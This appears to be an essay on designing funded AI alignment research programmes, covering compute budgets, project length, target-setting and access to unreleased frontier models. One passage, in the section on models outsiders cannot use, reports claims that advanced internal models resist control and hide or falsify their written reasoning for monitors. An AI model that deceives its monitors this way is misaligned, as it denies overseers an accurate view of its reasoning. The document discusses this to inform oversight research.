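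Alignment work that people find hard to check will probably hold its value longest. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents will be least trustworthy on those tasks, because nobody can reliably grade the results. If they are right, a program should expect experiments and coding to get much cheaper while the cost of judging what the experiments mean stays about the same. Ammann's plan partly accounts for this, since one of its four lines of work on tools aims to help a small group of people direct and audit a much larger number of AI agents.

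Spending has also changed, and an agency that copied the staffing and budgets of an older ARPA program would badly misjudge what its teams need. ARIA expects a blue team of two to four people to use up to £200,000 of computing per eight-week cycle on average. Over 40 working days, that is £5,000 a day, or £1,250 to £2,500 per person. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so ARIA's teams could use roughly as much per person as a typical researcher there. They could not match the heaviest users, who according to Udinmwen used $23,000 a day. Over eight cycles, a team's computing could cost £1.6 million, about half of a typical award.

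A program can succeed despite fast technical progress if its planners allow for it. The planners of Lockheed's electronic pilot's assistant correctly counted on faster computers. But they could rely on a steady trend in hardware, and they knew what the extra speed would let them do. Progress in AI is harder to plan for, because a stronger model may do a program's work, make its tests useless or behave in a way that nobody expected.

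### Models that outsiders cannot use

A program can also fall behind because its teams never see the most advanced models. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these models have been hard or even impossible to control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others question whether the companies should train new ones at all.

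Most of the sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't easily judge how typical their fears are. There is public evidence of the gap in ability, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither company's reply was a denial. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

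If Anthropic is right about that, some of the most urgent alignment work concerns systems that no government-funded team can examine. The sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Researchers outside the companies often read a model's written reasoning to tell whether it has recognized a test. A program could spend three years improving that method on public models without learning that it had already stopped working on the private ones.

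The news also complicates ARIA's decision about applications. In early 2026, ARIA rejected the idea that developers might keep the riskiest AI from the public. By November, people inside two leading companies were arguing for withholding it. ARIA may still have been right, because the models already on sale are dangerous enough to matter and withholding is still only being debated. But a program that changes direction whenever the outlook changes could easily have to change back.

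Access to models depends on the AI companies, and a program could get it in a few ways. Kraprayoon's consortium would trade early research results for access. Under ARIA's canceled call, a leading AI company could have set up the nonprofit itself and licensed technology to it, although there is no sign that any company meant to. In TrojAI, teams sent in software for NIST to run on secret models. A company could likewise run a program's auditing tools on its internal models without releasing anything confidential. Someone independent would have to observe the tests, because the company would have an interest in a good score.

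Cybersecurity avoids much of this difficulty. A blue team can find its proofs with a public model, and if the specification and the assumptions about the hardware are right, the proofs hold even against an attacker with a much better model. The red team still has the access problem, because it can only imitate attackers whose AI is no better than the AI it is allowed to use. An attack that fails in 2027 with a public model may succeed with a private one, especially if it exploits something the proof doesn't cover.

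### Would shorter projects help?

Funders can make projects shorter so that fewer of them outlive their purpose. DARPA's AI Forge limits its university projects to a year. Another ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, funds tool-building for 3 to 12 months and fundamental research for 6 to 18 months, according to a grant listing by fundsforNGOs.

But Safeguarded AI's main delay came before the project began. Dalrymple published the first thesis in early 2024, and the machine-learning institution was supposed to start work in early 2026. ARIA would have spent about two years choosing a team for a two-year job. The cybersecurity call allowed 15 weeks from publication to planned start. Shortening the time before projects start may therefore help more than shortening the projects themselves. ARPA-E can spend 18 months designing a program, so if its projects lasted only a year, the design would take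 longer than the research.

Some kinds of work also cannot be done in short projects. ARIA's *Funded projects* says the theorists in Safeguarded AI are supposed to produce a single, "dissertation-length" definition of the languages in which other teams will write models and proofs. A partial definition after eight weeks would be of little use, and the teams building the software need it to stay the same once they start. A year is too short to found a secure nonprofit laboratory, let alone to recruit people who would have to leave permanent jobs for it. Researchers also could not find out in a year whether an AI system stays safe through several years of real use.

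Frequent changes of target also give a tired or anxious team more chances to settle for something easier. A project with eight cycles chooses a new target seven times. If there is a 20 percent chance of settling each time, the chance that the team never does so is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 percent. The 20 percent is invented, and ARIA has to approve every new target, which should reduce it. But the staff who approve the targets need good demonstrations by the end of 2027, so they may accept easier targets too.

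ARIA has used both schedules, starting its long theory projects before its short software cycles. An alignment program could do the same. It could give teams that build auditing tools a new set of sealed models every few months, because old models soon stop being a fair test. Researchers who study how far more capable systems might fail would need several years, and the manager could review their work by checking whether a recent model had made their question obsolete. In this field, a manager can often judge that sooner than whether the researchers have met a milestone.
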